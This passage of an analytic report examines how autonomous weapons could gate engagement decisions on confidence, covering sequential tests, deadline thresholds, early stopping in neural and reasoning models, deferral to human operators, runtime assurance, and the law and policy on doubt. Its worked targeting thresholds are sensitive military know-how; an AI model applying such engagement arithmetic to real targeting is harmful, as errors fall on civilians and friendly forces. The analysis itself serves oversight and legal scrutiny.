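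The threshold formulas are approximations, because the total usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The true error rates can therefore exceed the intended ones, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. Thresholds of ln(1/α) and ln β keep both error rates within their intended limits, and at the strict limits a weapon would need, they delay the decision very little. In the example below, the upper threshold rises from 6.86 to 6.91, which adds less than a tenth of a look.

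### A worked example

Suppose commanders accept a false-engagement rate of 0.1% and a missed-threat rate of 5%. The upper threshold is ln(0.95/0.001) = +6.86 and the lower one is ln(0.05/0.999) = −2.99. Suppose also that each look at a hostile track adds 0.7 on average, which roughly doubles the odds that it is hostile. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives Wald's formula for the average length of the test, which divides the average final total by the average gain per look. For a hostile track, 95% of runs end at the upper threshold and 5% at the lower one:

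(0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99) / 0.7 ≈ 9 looks

If the radar looks once a second, that fits easily into the 25 looks it can take while still leaving time for a second shot at the Mach 2 missile described earlier. If friendly tracks lower the total by 0.7 per look, the system dismisses them even faster, after about 4 looks, because the lower threshold is closer to zero. A test with a fixed number of looks would need about 16 for every track, assuming normally distributed measurement errors.

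If jamming cuts the average gain to 0.2 per look, the same formula gives about 32 looks, which exceeds the budget of 25. Only about a third of hostile tracks would then reach the upper threshold in time.

A better stopping rule can't solve this problem. With 25 looks of that quality, even the best possible rule would miss about 47% of hostile tracks if it held false engagements to 0.1%. Keeping missed threats to 5% would mean engaging about 6.5% of friendly tracks. Unless the ship gets another source of evidence, its commanders have to accept more errors.

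The 0.1% limit applies to the share of friendly tracks that are engaged, not the share of engagements that involve friendly tracks. The upper threshold corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 950 in the earlier base-rate example, where about 9% of the matching tracks were friendly.

### How a deadline moves the thresholds

Wald's thresholds stay fixed because his test has no deadline. When time is limited, designers can find the best thresholds by backward induction, which starts at the deadline and works back to the present.

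Suppose each look from a sensor classifies a track as hostile or friendly and is right 80% of the time. A false engagement and a missed threat each carry a loss of 1, and each look adds a loss of 0.02. When no looks remain, the system should engage if the track is more than 50% likely to be hostile. With one look left and a 70% chance that the track is hostile, engaging at once has an expected loss of 0.30, the chance that the track is friendly. Taking the look and following its result has an expected loss of 0.22, which is 0.20 for the chance of error plus 0.02 for the look, so the system should wait. The two losses are equal at 78%, and above that the system should engage. The calculation for two looks left uses these results as the expected loss of waiting, and each earlier stage uses the results of the stage after it in the same way.

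| Looks left | Errors equally costly: dismiss below / act above | False engagement four times as costly: dismiss below / act above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6% / 93.4% | 10.9% / 98.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% / 90.4% | 23.4% / 97.5% |
| 1 | 22.0% / 78.0% | 51.3% / 93.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% / 50.0% | 80.0% / 80.0% |

The thresholds converge because each remaining look is a chance to correct a mistaken impression, and that chance loses value as the looks run out. They meet at the probability where the two errors have equal expected loss, which is the loss from a false engagement divided by the sum of the losses from both errors. In *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016), the threshold at the final sample likewise depends only on the base rates and the losses from error.

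If a false engagement is four times as bad as a missed threat, the system dismisses a track at the deadline even when it is 75% likely to be hostile. If a missed threat is four times as bad instead, the thresholds meet at 20%, and the ship fires at some tracks that are probably friendly. Commanders may find either result unacceptable, which is a reason to calculate the thresholds before they agree on how to weigh the two errors, or to choose a fallback other than engaging or dismissing.

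Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that the thresholds narrow in this way for many kinds of deadline, including uncertain ones. In their simulations, a higher penalty for waiting brought the thresholds closer together throughout. Greater uncertainty about the deadline made them narrow earlier, because time might run out at any moment. A higher penalty for missing the deadline did too, but the shift grew roughly in proportion to the penalty's logarithm, so even a penalty 500 times as large did not make the system decide at once.

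The proof has exceptions that matter for defence. If missing the deadline is less than half as bad as making an error, the thresholds can move apart near the end, because running out of time is then better than guessing. The proof also assumes that the deadline becomes more likely to arrive the longer the system has waited. An aircraft that might fire either when it first comes into range or on a much later pass does not fit that assumption, and the best thresholds might widen again once the first danger is over.

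Designers also have to set a penalty for waiting. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test that earns the same reward for any detection before a hard deadline. With normally distributed measurements, the best such test never declares a detection early. A ship's system designed that way would use all 25 seconds on every threat, although an earlier shot leaves more time for the next track. The penalty for waiting therefore depends on the number of tracks and the time left. *CC-AOS* (2026) trains one model that takes the penalty for looking and the remaining time as inputs, so it can be used under different conditions.

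### When the test's assumptions fail

Wald and Wolfowitz's proof holds only if the observations are independent, the likelihoods are correct and the target belongs to one of the two classes. None of these conditions is safe to assume in combat.

When looks depend on each other, two fixed thresholds are generally no longer optimal, according to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026). The loss from using them anyway can be small if designers know how the looks are related. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015), where each measurement depended partly on the one before, the best test needed 7.45 observations on average, and a test with constant thresholds needed 7.73.

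Ignoring correlation between measurement errors does far more damage. If each error in the worked example persisted for three looks, the system would count the same evidence three times and engage about 4% of friendly tracks instead of 0.1%.

Wrong likelihoods are harmless when they understate the evidence but dangerous when they overstate it. *A method of detecting radio transients* (2010) points out that a test tuned to the weakest signal its designers expect loses nothing when the signal is stronger. If a badly calibrated classifier instead doubles every log-likelihood ratio, the system in the worked example decides in about half as many looks, which would look like an improvement in a trial that measured only speed, but it engages about 1.5% of friendly tracks.

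A target between the two classes produces a long wait and an unreliable answer. In the coin example, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time takes 234.5 tosses on average to classify, and Wald's test classifies it as biased 48% of the time. On the ship, a target whose looks neither raise nor lower the total on average would reach the upper threshold about a third of the time, after about 20 looks, because random errors eventually carry the total to one threshold or the other.

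A target unlike either class can be worse, because the test compares two explanations without checking that either one fits. Suppose a new type of civilian drone produces a measurement that a hostile aircraft would produce once in a million looks and a friendly one once in a billion. The ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.91, so a single look takes the total past the upper threshold.

Adding classes such as "decoy" or "civilian drone" helps with the types that designers can foresee. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) describes a version of the test that selects a class only when the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for every other class by a set margin. A neural network learns the likelihood ratios from examples. The system still needs a separate check for unfamiliar input to handle types that nobody listed.

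Designers also rarely know how informative each look will be, so a long wait suggests that the evidence is weak. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, modelled a decision-maker in this position and found that quick decisions are more likely to be right than slow ones. Tracks still undecided late in the time budget are therefore likely to include a high share of jammed and unfamiliar targets, and a deadline lowers the threshold for action on these same tracks.

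### Networks that stop early

Wald's test reduces the number of observations needed for a decision, while an early-exit neural network reduces the computing spent on each one. The network has small classifiers attached at several depths. As *SQUAD* (2026) describes, each classifier produces an answer from the layers completed so far, and the network stops once a classifier's confidence is high enough. It therefore uses fewer layers for easy images than for hard ones.

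*Adaptive AI* (2026) tested a vision network with four exits, which are points where it can stop and give an answer. A confidence threshold of 0.7 cut the average number of operations per frame by 41% and lowered accuracy by about 1%. The network classified some images correctly at an early exit but incorrectly at the last one, so more computing does not always improve the answer.

Early exits save little time compared with the time a ship has available. The two-camera drone detector that Suttorp and colleagues built takes about 26 milliseconds per frame, so a 41% saving would be about 11 milliseconds, while one more radar look might take a second. Early exits matter more on a battery-powered drone or in a headquarters with many thousands of images to sort.

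A network may also fail to save time when it matters. According to *SQUAD*, exit thresholds are often unreliable because the confidence scores behind them are poorly calibrated. *ExitLUT* (2026) notes that calculating those scores uses up part of the saving. On new data, lowering the threshold does not necessarily keep the slowest cases within a hard time limit, according to *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026). A weapon's designers therefore have to allow enough time for every image to reach the last layer, particularly since an opponent may try to make that happen.

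*BEACON* (2026), which identifies how radio signals encode their data, decides when to exit by predicting whether deeper layers would help. This is closer to the logic of backward induction than a plain confidence threshold is, because a doubtful answer justifies more computing only if the computing is likely to improve it.

Language models gain much less from early exits. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the largest share of layers each of several models could skip while losing no more than about five points of accuracy. Their test was unrealistically favorable because it used advance knowledge of how closely each layer's output matched the final one. On a test of general knowledge, the older Llama2-7B could skip 4.7%, Llama3-8B 0.18% and Qwen3-8B 0.10%. The best result was 7.3%, for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open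 model. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to newer training methods that leave fewer redundant layers. However, they did not retrain the models for early exit, and such retraining can improve the results.

### Reasoning models that think for longer

Stopping early can save more time in reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A controller can interrupt the chain at intervals, ask for a provisional answer and stop if the model is confident enough. A fixed cut-off such as 0.9 works poorly across different sets of questions, according to *LYNX* (2025), which sets the cut-off by conformal prediction instead.

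A model that stops only when its confidence reaches an upper threshold will keep working on the hardest cases until its budget runs out. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold that rises as the model works, so that a run ends early if its confidence grows too slowly. Both thresholds are set from tolerated error rates, using 50 calibration problems with known answers. When a quarter of the test problems were beyond the model's ability, the upper threshold alone produced most of the token savings. When half or three-quarters were, many runs never reached the upper threshold, and adding the lower one gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. The lower threshold's error rate was harder to control when the calibration problems needed shorter reasoning than the test problems, which would be a risk for a military system calibrated on routine cases.

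*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses a method close to Wald's that avoids the calibration problems. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the model's provisional answer is becoming more stable. If there is no such trend, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The controller can therefore check after every step without raising the risk of a false alarm. A second gambler bets that the answer is becoming less stable, and if that gambler wins, the run ends without an answer.

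This method answered 57% of mathematics problems correctly with half the usual tokens, compared with 44% for the best version of *Conformal Thinking*. The gap narrowed when neither method could abandon a problem, with scores of 56.7% and 54.5%. Running every problem to the end gave 73%, so halving the computation still reduced accuracy substantially. The guarantee covers only the trend in the signal. It does not limit how often the model stops on a wrong answer, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

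Wrong answers tend to take longer, much as Fudenberg and colleagues' model would predict. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) found that correct runs averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Confidence tended to rise over time even in incorrect runs, so high confidence late in a run was poor evidence of a right answer. The paper's method therefore requires more confidence after the first steps and also stops runs whose confidence stays low or unstable. It used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning.

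This conflicts with the rule for deadlines. Backward induction lowers the confidence needed to act as time runs out, but Hosseini and colleagues' results suggest that confidence late in a run is less reliable. A military system that reasons under a deadline would need to recalibrate its confidence for each stage of the run before applying the falling thresholds. At 100 tokens a second, 25,000 tokens take more than four minutes, so the problem is more relevant to headquarters planning strikes than to ships under missile attack.

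Longer reasoning also adds no new evidence about the target unless the model can request some. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to language models by asking the same question repeatedly until one answer has a clear enough lead over the next. This shows which answer the model gives most often, but extra samples, like extra sweeps from the same radar, can't correct an error that most of them share.

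## What the system does when evidence falls short

Some tracks stay between the two thresholds until time has nearly run out. The system can then check a different sensor, take only actions that would do little harm if it is wrong, pass the case to a person, or switch to its fallback. The fallback comes last because it leaves both the doubt and the risk of error in place.

### Another sensor or a lesser action

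A check is worth the time only if one of its possible results would change what the system does. Suppose a ship may fire when a track is more than 97.5% likely to be hostile and may dismiss it below 10%, and one track stands at 91%. An infrared look takes 2 seconds and either multiplies or divides the odds that the track is hostile by three. By Bayes' rule, this moves the probability to 97% or 77%, and neither allows the ship to fire or dismiss the track. A query to another ship's radar takes 8 seconds and multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which moves the probability to 99% or 50%, so it could permit firing. Two infrared looks that both indicated a hostile track would also raise the probability to 99%, but only if their errors were independent.

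Checks take time and can create other risks. A ship that switches on its radar gives away its position, and a camera pointed at one track doesn't cover the others.

While the system is uncertain, it can still take actions that do less harm than firing. If a false engagement is four times as bad as a missed threat, firing at the deadline requires a track to be at least 80% likely to be hostile. Decoys, such as clouds of metal strips that draw a missile away, require much less certainty. If they would defeat half of all attacks, and wasting them is a hundredth as bad as a missed threat, they are worth launching whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%. A track at 50% therefore justifies launching decoys, turning and alerting the crew, but not firing a missile. The same arithmetic supports Oktenli's proposal to withdraw a weapon's permissions one at a time.

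Lesser actions also carry risks. Decoys can run out, and they can divert a missile toward another ship. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Exocets that had apparently followed decoys away from British warships hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and killed 12 people. Even pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft to learn more about it can look to the pilot like the start of an attack.

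### When the machine should decline to answer

The theory of when a machine should decline a case and hand it to a person comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a declined case carries a loss of d, which covers the effort of having a person review it. The machine should decline whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds d. If d is 0.1, it declines every case in which it is less than 90% confident.

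The two military errors rarely carry equal losses, so a weapon needs a separate limit for each. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the loss from a false engagement and M the loss from a missed threat:

engage if (1 − p) · F < d

dismiss if p · M < d

defer otherwise

With F = 4, M = 1 and d = 0.1, the system engages above 97.5%, dismisses below 10% and defers in between. The sensor example uses these limits.

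Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while declining the same share of cases, if the probabilities are correct. The designer still has to choose what share to decline. Suppose a well-calibrated system sorts 1,000 tracks and is 99% confident about 600 of them, 90% about 250, 75% about 100 and 60% about the last 50.

| Tracks the machine keeps | Tracks it defers | Errors among those it keeps | Error rate |
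|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 76 | 7.6% |
| 950 | 50 | 56 | 5.9% |
| 850 | 150 | 31 | 3.6% |
| 600 | 400 | 6 | 1.0% |

A machine's coverage is the share of cases it keeps rather than defers to a person, and a risk-coverage curve plots error rate against coverage. As the machine defers more cases, starting with the least certain, it removes fewer errors per case. Deferring the 50 least certain tracks removes 20 errors, or one for every 2.5 tracks that a person examines. Deferring the 250 tracks at 90% confidence removes 25 errors, or one for every 10.

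The table includes only the machine's errors, so it overstates the benefit of deferral. If operators misjudge 20% of the tracks they receive, they make 30 errors on the 150 deferred tracks, where the machine would have made 45. Total errors then fall from 76 to 61 rather than to 31.

Unfamiliar input worsens the curve more. If 20 of the 600 most confident tracks belong to a new type of aircraft and the machine gets all of them wrong, the error rate among those 600 rises from 1% to more than 4%. Deferring every track outside the 600 would not remove any of these errors.

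### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral, although people are much better placed to judge some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) addresses this with a method called learning to defer. The machine uses past cases to learn when it tends to be right and when a particular person does, then passes on the cases that the person is more likely to judge correctly.

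In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) add "defer" to a classifier's list of labels so that it can pass cases to a human expert. Training rewards the network for choosing the true label, and also for choosing "defer" on any case the expert answered correctly. Given enough data, the trained system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than it is.

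Comparing the machine's confidence with the operator's likely accuracy can reverse the decision that a confidence threshold would produce. If the machine is 70% confident about a jammed track, deferring to an operator who sees the same jammed picture and would be right 60% of the time doesn't help. But a machine that is 92% confident should still defer if the operator has a flight plan that the machine lacks and would be right 98% of the time.

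The data needed to train a system to defer to operators is hard to collect. It must include what people decided on the same cases and what was actually true in each. Air-defence crews see very few real attacks, so most records would come from exercises, in which the crew expects an attack. A person's accuracy also changes with fatigue and workload, so a system trained on rested operators may defer too much to tired ones.

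### How many cases people can take

Deferral also fails if no operator is free to review the case. Suppose an air-defence centre receives 800 new tracks an hour, its system defers 15% of them, as in the third row of the table above, and two operators review the deferred cases, taking an average of 45 seconds per case. They would receive 120 cases an hour and could clear 160, so they appear to have time to spare.

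They don't have enough. The standard queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that operators handle them in order of arrival. Under those assumptions, a new case finds both operators busy 64% of the time. The mean wait is this probability divided by the spare capacity:

0.643 / (160 − 120) = 0.0161 hours ≈ 58 seconds

| Share of tracks deferred | Cases per hour | Mean wait, two operators | Mean wait, three operators |
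|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 3 s | under 1 s |
| 10% | 80 | 15 s | 2 s |
| 15% | 120 | 58 s | 7 s |
| 17.5% | 140 | 147 s | 12 s |
| 20% | 160 | grows without limit | 20 s |

With two operators and 120 cases an hour, the mean wait would be 58 seconds, and the operator would need another 45 seconds to decide each case. About 70% of cases would still be undecided 41 seconds after they arrived, too late for even one shot at the Mach 2 missile. A third operator would cut the mean wait to 7 seconds. With only two, a slightly more cautious threshold, which deferred 17.5% of tracks instead of 15%, would raise the mean wait to nearly two and a half minutes.

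The model's assumption about how long cases take makes its estimated wait too long, since the mean wait would roughly halve if every case took exactly 45 seconds. But the model also leaves out a cause of longer waits, which is that deferred cases tend to arrive in bunches because bad weather or jamming makes many tracks doubtful at once.

Operators can take the case with the nearest deadline first, which helps urgent cases but delays the rest. The system could also defer fewer cases as the queue grows. Chow's rule implies this if d, the penalty for deferring, includes the harm done by waiting, but the machine would then decide more cases alone when its evidence is worst. Designers therefore have to know how many operators there are before they set a confidence threshold, and decide what happens to a case that no operator reaches.

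### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance hands control to a backup controller rather than to a person. Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always work correctly. They can pair it with a simple backup that they can prove does, and with a monitor that switches between the two. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

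The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross, and the backup's only manoeuvre is a turn at 1 g. The turn's radius is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, or 50² / 9.8 ≈ 255 metres. If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone can cover another 25 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 280 metres from the boundary, however confident the main controller is.

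American F-16 fighters carry a system that applies the same logic to a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. Oktenli similarly demands that a mechanism outside the AI model enforce the model's limits.

Runtime assurance suits limits that a simple device can measure. A monitor can stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, after a set time, or while its IFF receiver is broken. It can't stop the weapon from firing at airliners unless it can recognise them, which is the problem the complex classifier was meant to solve. Runtime assurance also depends on having a state that is safe for everyone. A fighter climbing with its wings level is in such a state, but a warship with an unidentified aircraft closing on it may not have one.

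### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

Holding fire protects an airliner that has strayed towards a warship, but it exposes the ship if the track is an attacker. Suppose 100 tracks are still undecided at their deadlines and 75 of them are hostile. Holding fire on all of them would miss 75 threats, while firing on all of them would lead to 25 false engagements. If only one of the 100 is hostile, as might happen near an airline route in peacetime, firing would destroy 99 harmless aircraft to stop one attacker.

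The system's fallback, the action it takes when evidence falls short, has to suit the place, the level of alert and the class of target. A commander might set the system to fire by default on anything flying at supersonic speed a few metres above the sea, and to hold fire on anything at an airliner's height and speed. A setting can become dangerous if it stays in place after circumstances change, for example if a ship leaves a battle for a busy air corridor with its weapons still set to fire by default. One safeguard is to have a fire-by-default setting expire after a few hours unless a commander renews it.

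Aborting has drawbacks even for a loitering munition. It will eventually run out of fuel and come down, so its designers also have to decide where it goes and whether it disarms itself first.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

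Together, these rules resemble a confidence-gated design whose fallback is to hold fire. The attacker keeps checking while feasible and does not attack if doubt remains.

These rules apply less clearly to the ship. Under article 49, they cover fighting at sea and in the air only where it may affect civilians on land. For other naval and air operations, article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, applies a presumption to doubtful cases involving protected vessels and aircraft, including civil airliners, but it isn't binding. An incoming missile raises no question of civilian status, so the law on doubt matters mainly for slower, ambiguous tracks.

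The Protocol does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified it, Britain declared that article 50 applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Britain added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

The United States has never ratified the Protocol. Earlier editions of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This moves the American position closer to the Protocol, but a gap probably remains, because information can indicate that a building is a military objective and still leave doubt.

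### Whether legal doubt can be a number

A machine can't apply "substantial doubt" without a threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether any threshold can express the legal test. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful in principle. They expected designers to need algorithms that measure doubt precisely and adjust to the weapon's situation. On that view, expressing the test as a number is a hard engineering problem but possible in principle.

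The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has long held that these laws require human judgement about particular circumstances, which people can't transfer to a machine. American policy guidance from 2013 on strikes outside active war zones gives this view some support. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, but it never gave a percentage.

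Much of the disagreement is about what the confidence figure would measure. Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A classifier's 95% confidence that an object is a certain model of truck does little to establish either condition. It also does not show whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. An attack at 95% confidence could breach article 57 if another sensor was available and there was time to use it, but might be lawful if no further check was possible.

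A staff that approves 1,000 targets, each with well-calibrated confidence of 95%, should expect about 50 of them to be wrong, even though it may have only slight doubt about any single target. The Protocol's rules address doubt about a person or an object, and lawyers have no agreed way to apply them to a known error rate across a list.

Meeting a numerical confidence threshold can't by itself make an attack lawful. This is a stronger objection to thresholds than the objection that required certainty varies with the circumstances, since a threshold can vary with the stakes too. But any weapon that acts on a confidence score already has a threshold, and writing it down at least lets a legal adviser see it and object.

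### The American directive and its revision

The nearest existing rule to confidence-gated speed is a clause in the Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to its constraints, and that it will end the engagement or seek operator input if it can't. That phrase refers to the confidence of the officials who approve the weapon, not to the machine's own confidence score.

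Scharre (2023), who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, points out that the 2012 version of the clause limited only the duration of an engagement. The 2023 version added a geographic limit and left room for other constraints. It also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a weaker requirement.

A weapon triggers the clause if it leaves its assigned area. Low confidence in its target triggers the clause only if commanders have made a minimum confidence level one of the weapon's constraints, which the wording allows but does not require. If a weapon breaches a constraint and no operator responds, it must stop, so the fallback is to hold fire.

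Other provisions reflect the fact that holding fire also carries risks. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects such as missiles, not people, as targets. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the duty to stop or ask still applies. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not "never engaging targets". The Pentagon's research chief must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

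This text may change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026 that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline and yearly reviews afterwards, and lists respect for the chain of command and operational authorities among the aims. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or whether a new version would keep the duty to stop or ask.

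The scope of the 2023 directive is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to headquarters staff may fall outside it, however fast it works and however low its confidence.

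Congress may close that gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Legislation described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. That legislation refers to human judgement but doesn't define it, so a 10-second veto might qualify.

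### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding.

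*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the draft wording weakened overnight. At about 2:00 a.m., the draft on the screen would have had the experts "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

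The two powers gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. Jurist also reports that most participating governments disagreed, saying the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

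The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step forward. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, because the United States and Russia can each veto the result. A treaty among willing states could require a weapon to stop or ask a human when its evidence is weak, but it would not bind those two countries unless they joined.

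## Showing uncertainty to the operator

A weapon that pauses for a human decision helps only if the operator can see what is uncertain. An operator with only a few seconds may take in just one symbol or number, and every format omits some information.

| Format | What the operator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How likely the answer is to be right, on a fine scale | The base rate behind the figure, and whether the doubt comes from noise or from ignorance |
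| Verbal grade, such as "likely hostile" | Roughly how strong the case is | Where the case falls within a wide band |
| Degraded or blended icon | At a glance, which tracks are doubtful | The exact figure and the reason for the doubt |
| Graded alarm, such as "caution" and "warning" | Which alerts to deal with first | Differences between alerts of the same grade |
| "Unknown" | That the system has no positive identification | How likely the target is to be hostile |
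| Notice of a failed sensor | What has gone wrong and what to check | How far the failure changes the probability |
| Notice of conditions outside the tested range | That the confidence figure may mean little | What the target is, and how wrong the figure might be |

### Words, icons and notices

Verbal grades avoid false precision, but people interpret the same grade differently. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled asking colleagues what odds they meant by "serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now attach ranges to such phrases, and "almost certain" covers 95% to 99%. If a ship may fire only above 97.5%, as in the earlier example, "almost certain" can describe a track above or below that threshold.

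A display can show falling confidence by blurring an icon, fading it or removing detail. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a 2017 review from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports that static symbols generally worked better than animated ones. In one target identification task, people did worse with a symbol and a written confidence level than with the symbol alone, perhaps because there was too much to read. The formats that users preferred did not always improve their decisions.

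*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) reports a contrasting result for text, from a small trial on a military map display. Users understood the situation better when a label always showed the probability of each target's identity than when they had to hover over a dot to read it. But the researchers paused the scenario at each decision point to question the users, so reading took no time away from other tasks.

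Graded alarms sort alerts by how likely they are to be real. Suppose a detector raises 24 alerts, of which 13 are real. With a single grade, every alert has a 54% chance of being real. If the detector can split them into 12 warnings, 10 of them real, and 12 cautions, 3 of them real, the operator can respond to a warning at once and check a caution before responding. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews several experiments with such alarms and reports that people generally trusted and relied on the higher grade more.

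A notice that a sensor has failed can change how an operator should interpret other evidence. Suppose hostile aircraft never answer an IFF query and 5% of friendly ones fail to. A missing reply multiplies by 20 the odds that a track is hostile. If the ship's own receiver is losing half of all replies, 52.5% of friendly aircraft seem silent, and a missing reply multiplies the odds by only 1.9. An operator who sees "no IFF reply" without the fault notice will give it far too much weight.

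Oktenli wants a notice beside every confidence figure when conditions lie outside the tested range. The experiments described below tested percentages and graphics but not such notices, so the case for the notices rests mostly on reasoning.

### What "unknown" means on a battlefield

*Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report (Bryant, 2009), describes a version of IFF for soldiers on foot. A device on the rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes back, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

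A soldier gets the same "unknown" response wherever a target fails to reply, but the chance that the target is hostile depends on who is nearby. Suppose friendly soldiers carry transponders that work 90% of the time. In a battle with 60 friendly and 40 hostile soldiers in view, 46 targets give no reply, and 87% of those are hostile. In a village with 50 friendly soldiers, 10 hostile ones and 40 civilians, 55 give no reply, and only 18% of those are hostile.

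Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people could use such a response well. Participants in a simulation used an imperfect aid to distinguish friend from foe, and the researchers told half of them how reliable its "unknown" response was. The researchers then judged whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little by comparing each person's readiness to fire with that of an ideal shooter.

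The ideal threshold for firing depends on the odds that the target is harmless and on how bad each error is relative to the other. If a false engagement is four times as bad as a missed threat, a soldier in the village should fire at an "unknown" only when the visible evidence, such as uniform and weapon, favours "hostile" by at least 18 to 1. In the battle, 0.6 to 1 is enough, so the soldier should fire even if the visible evidence slightly favours "friend".

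Participants who knew the aid's true reliability came closer to the ideal. The others found its reliability hard to estimate. Bryant adds that people relied on aids they trusted and trusted aids they believed to be reliable, but how reliable they believed an aid to be was not closely related to how much they relied on it. Someone can therefore have a fair idea of how often an aid is right and still rely on it too much.

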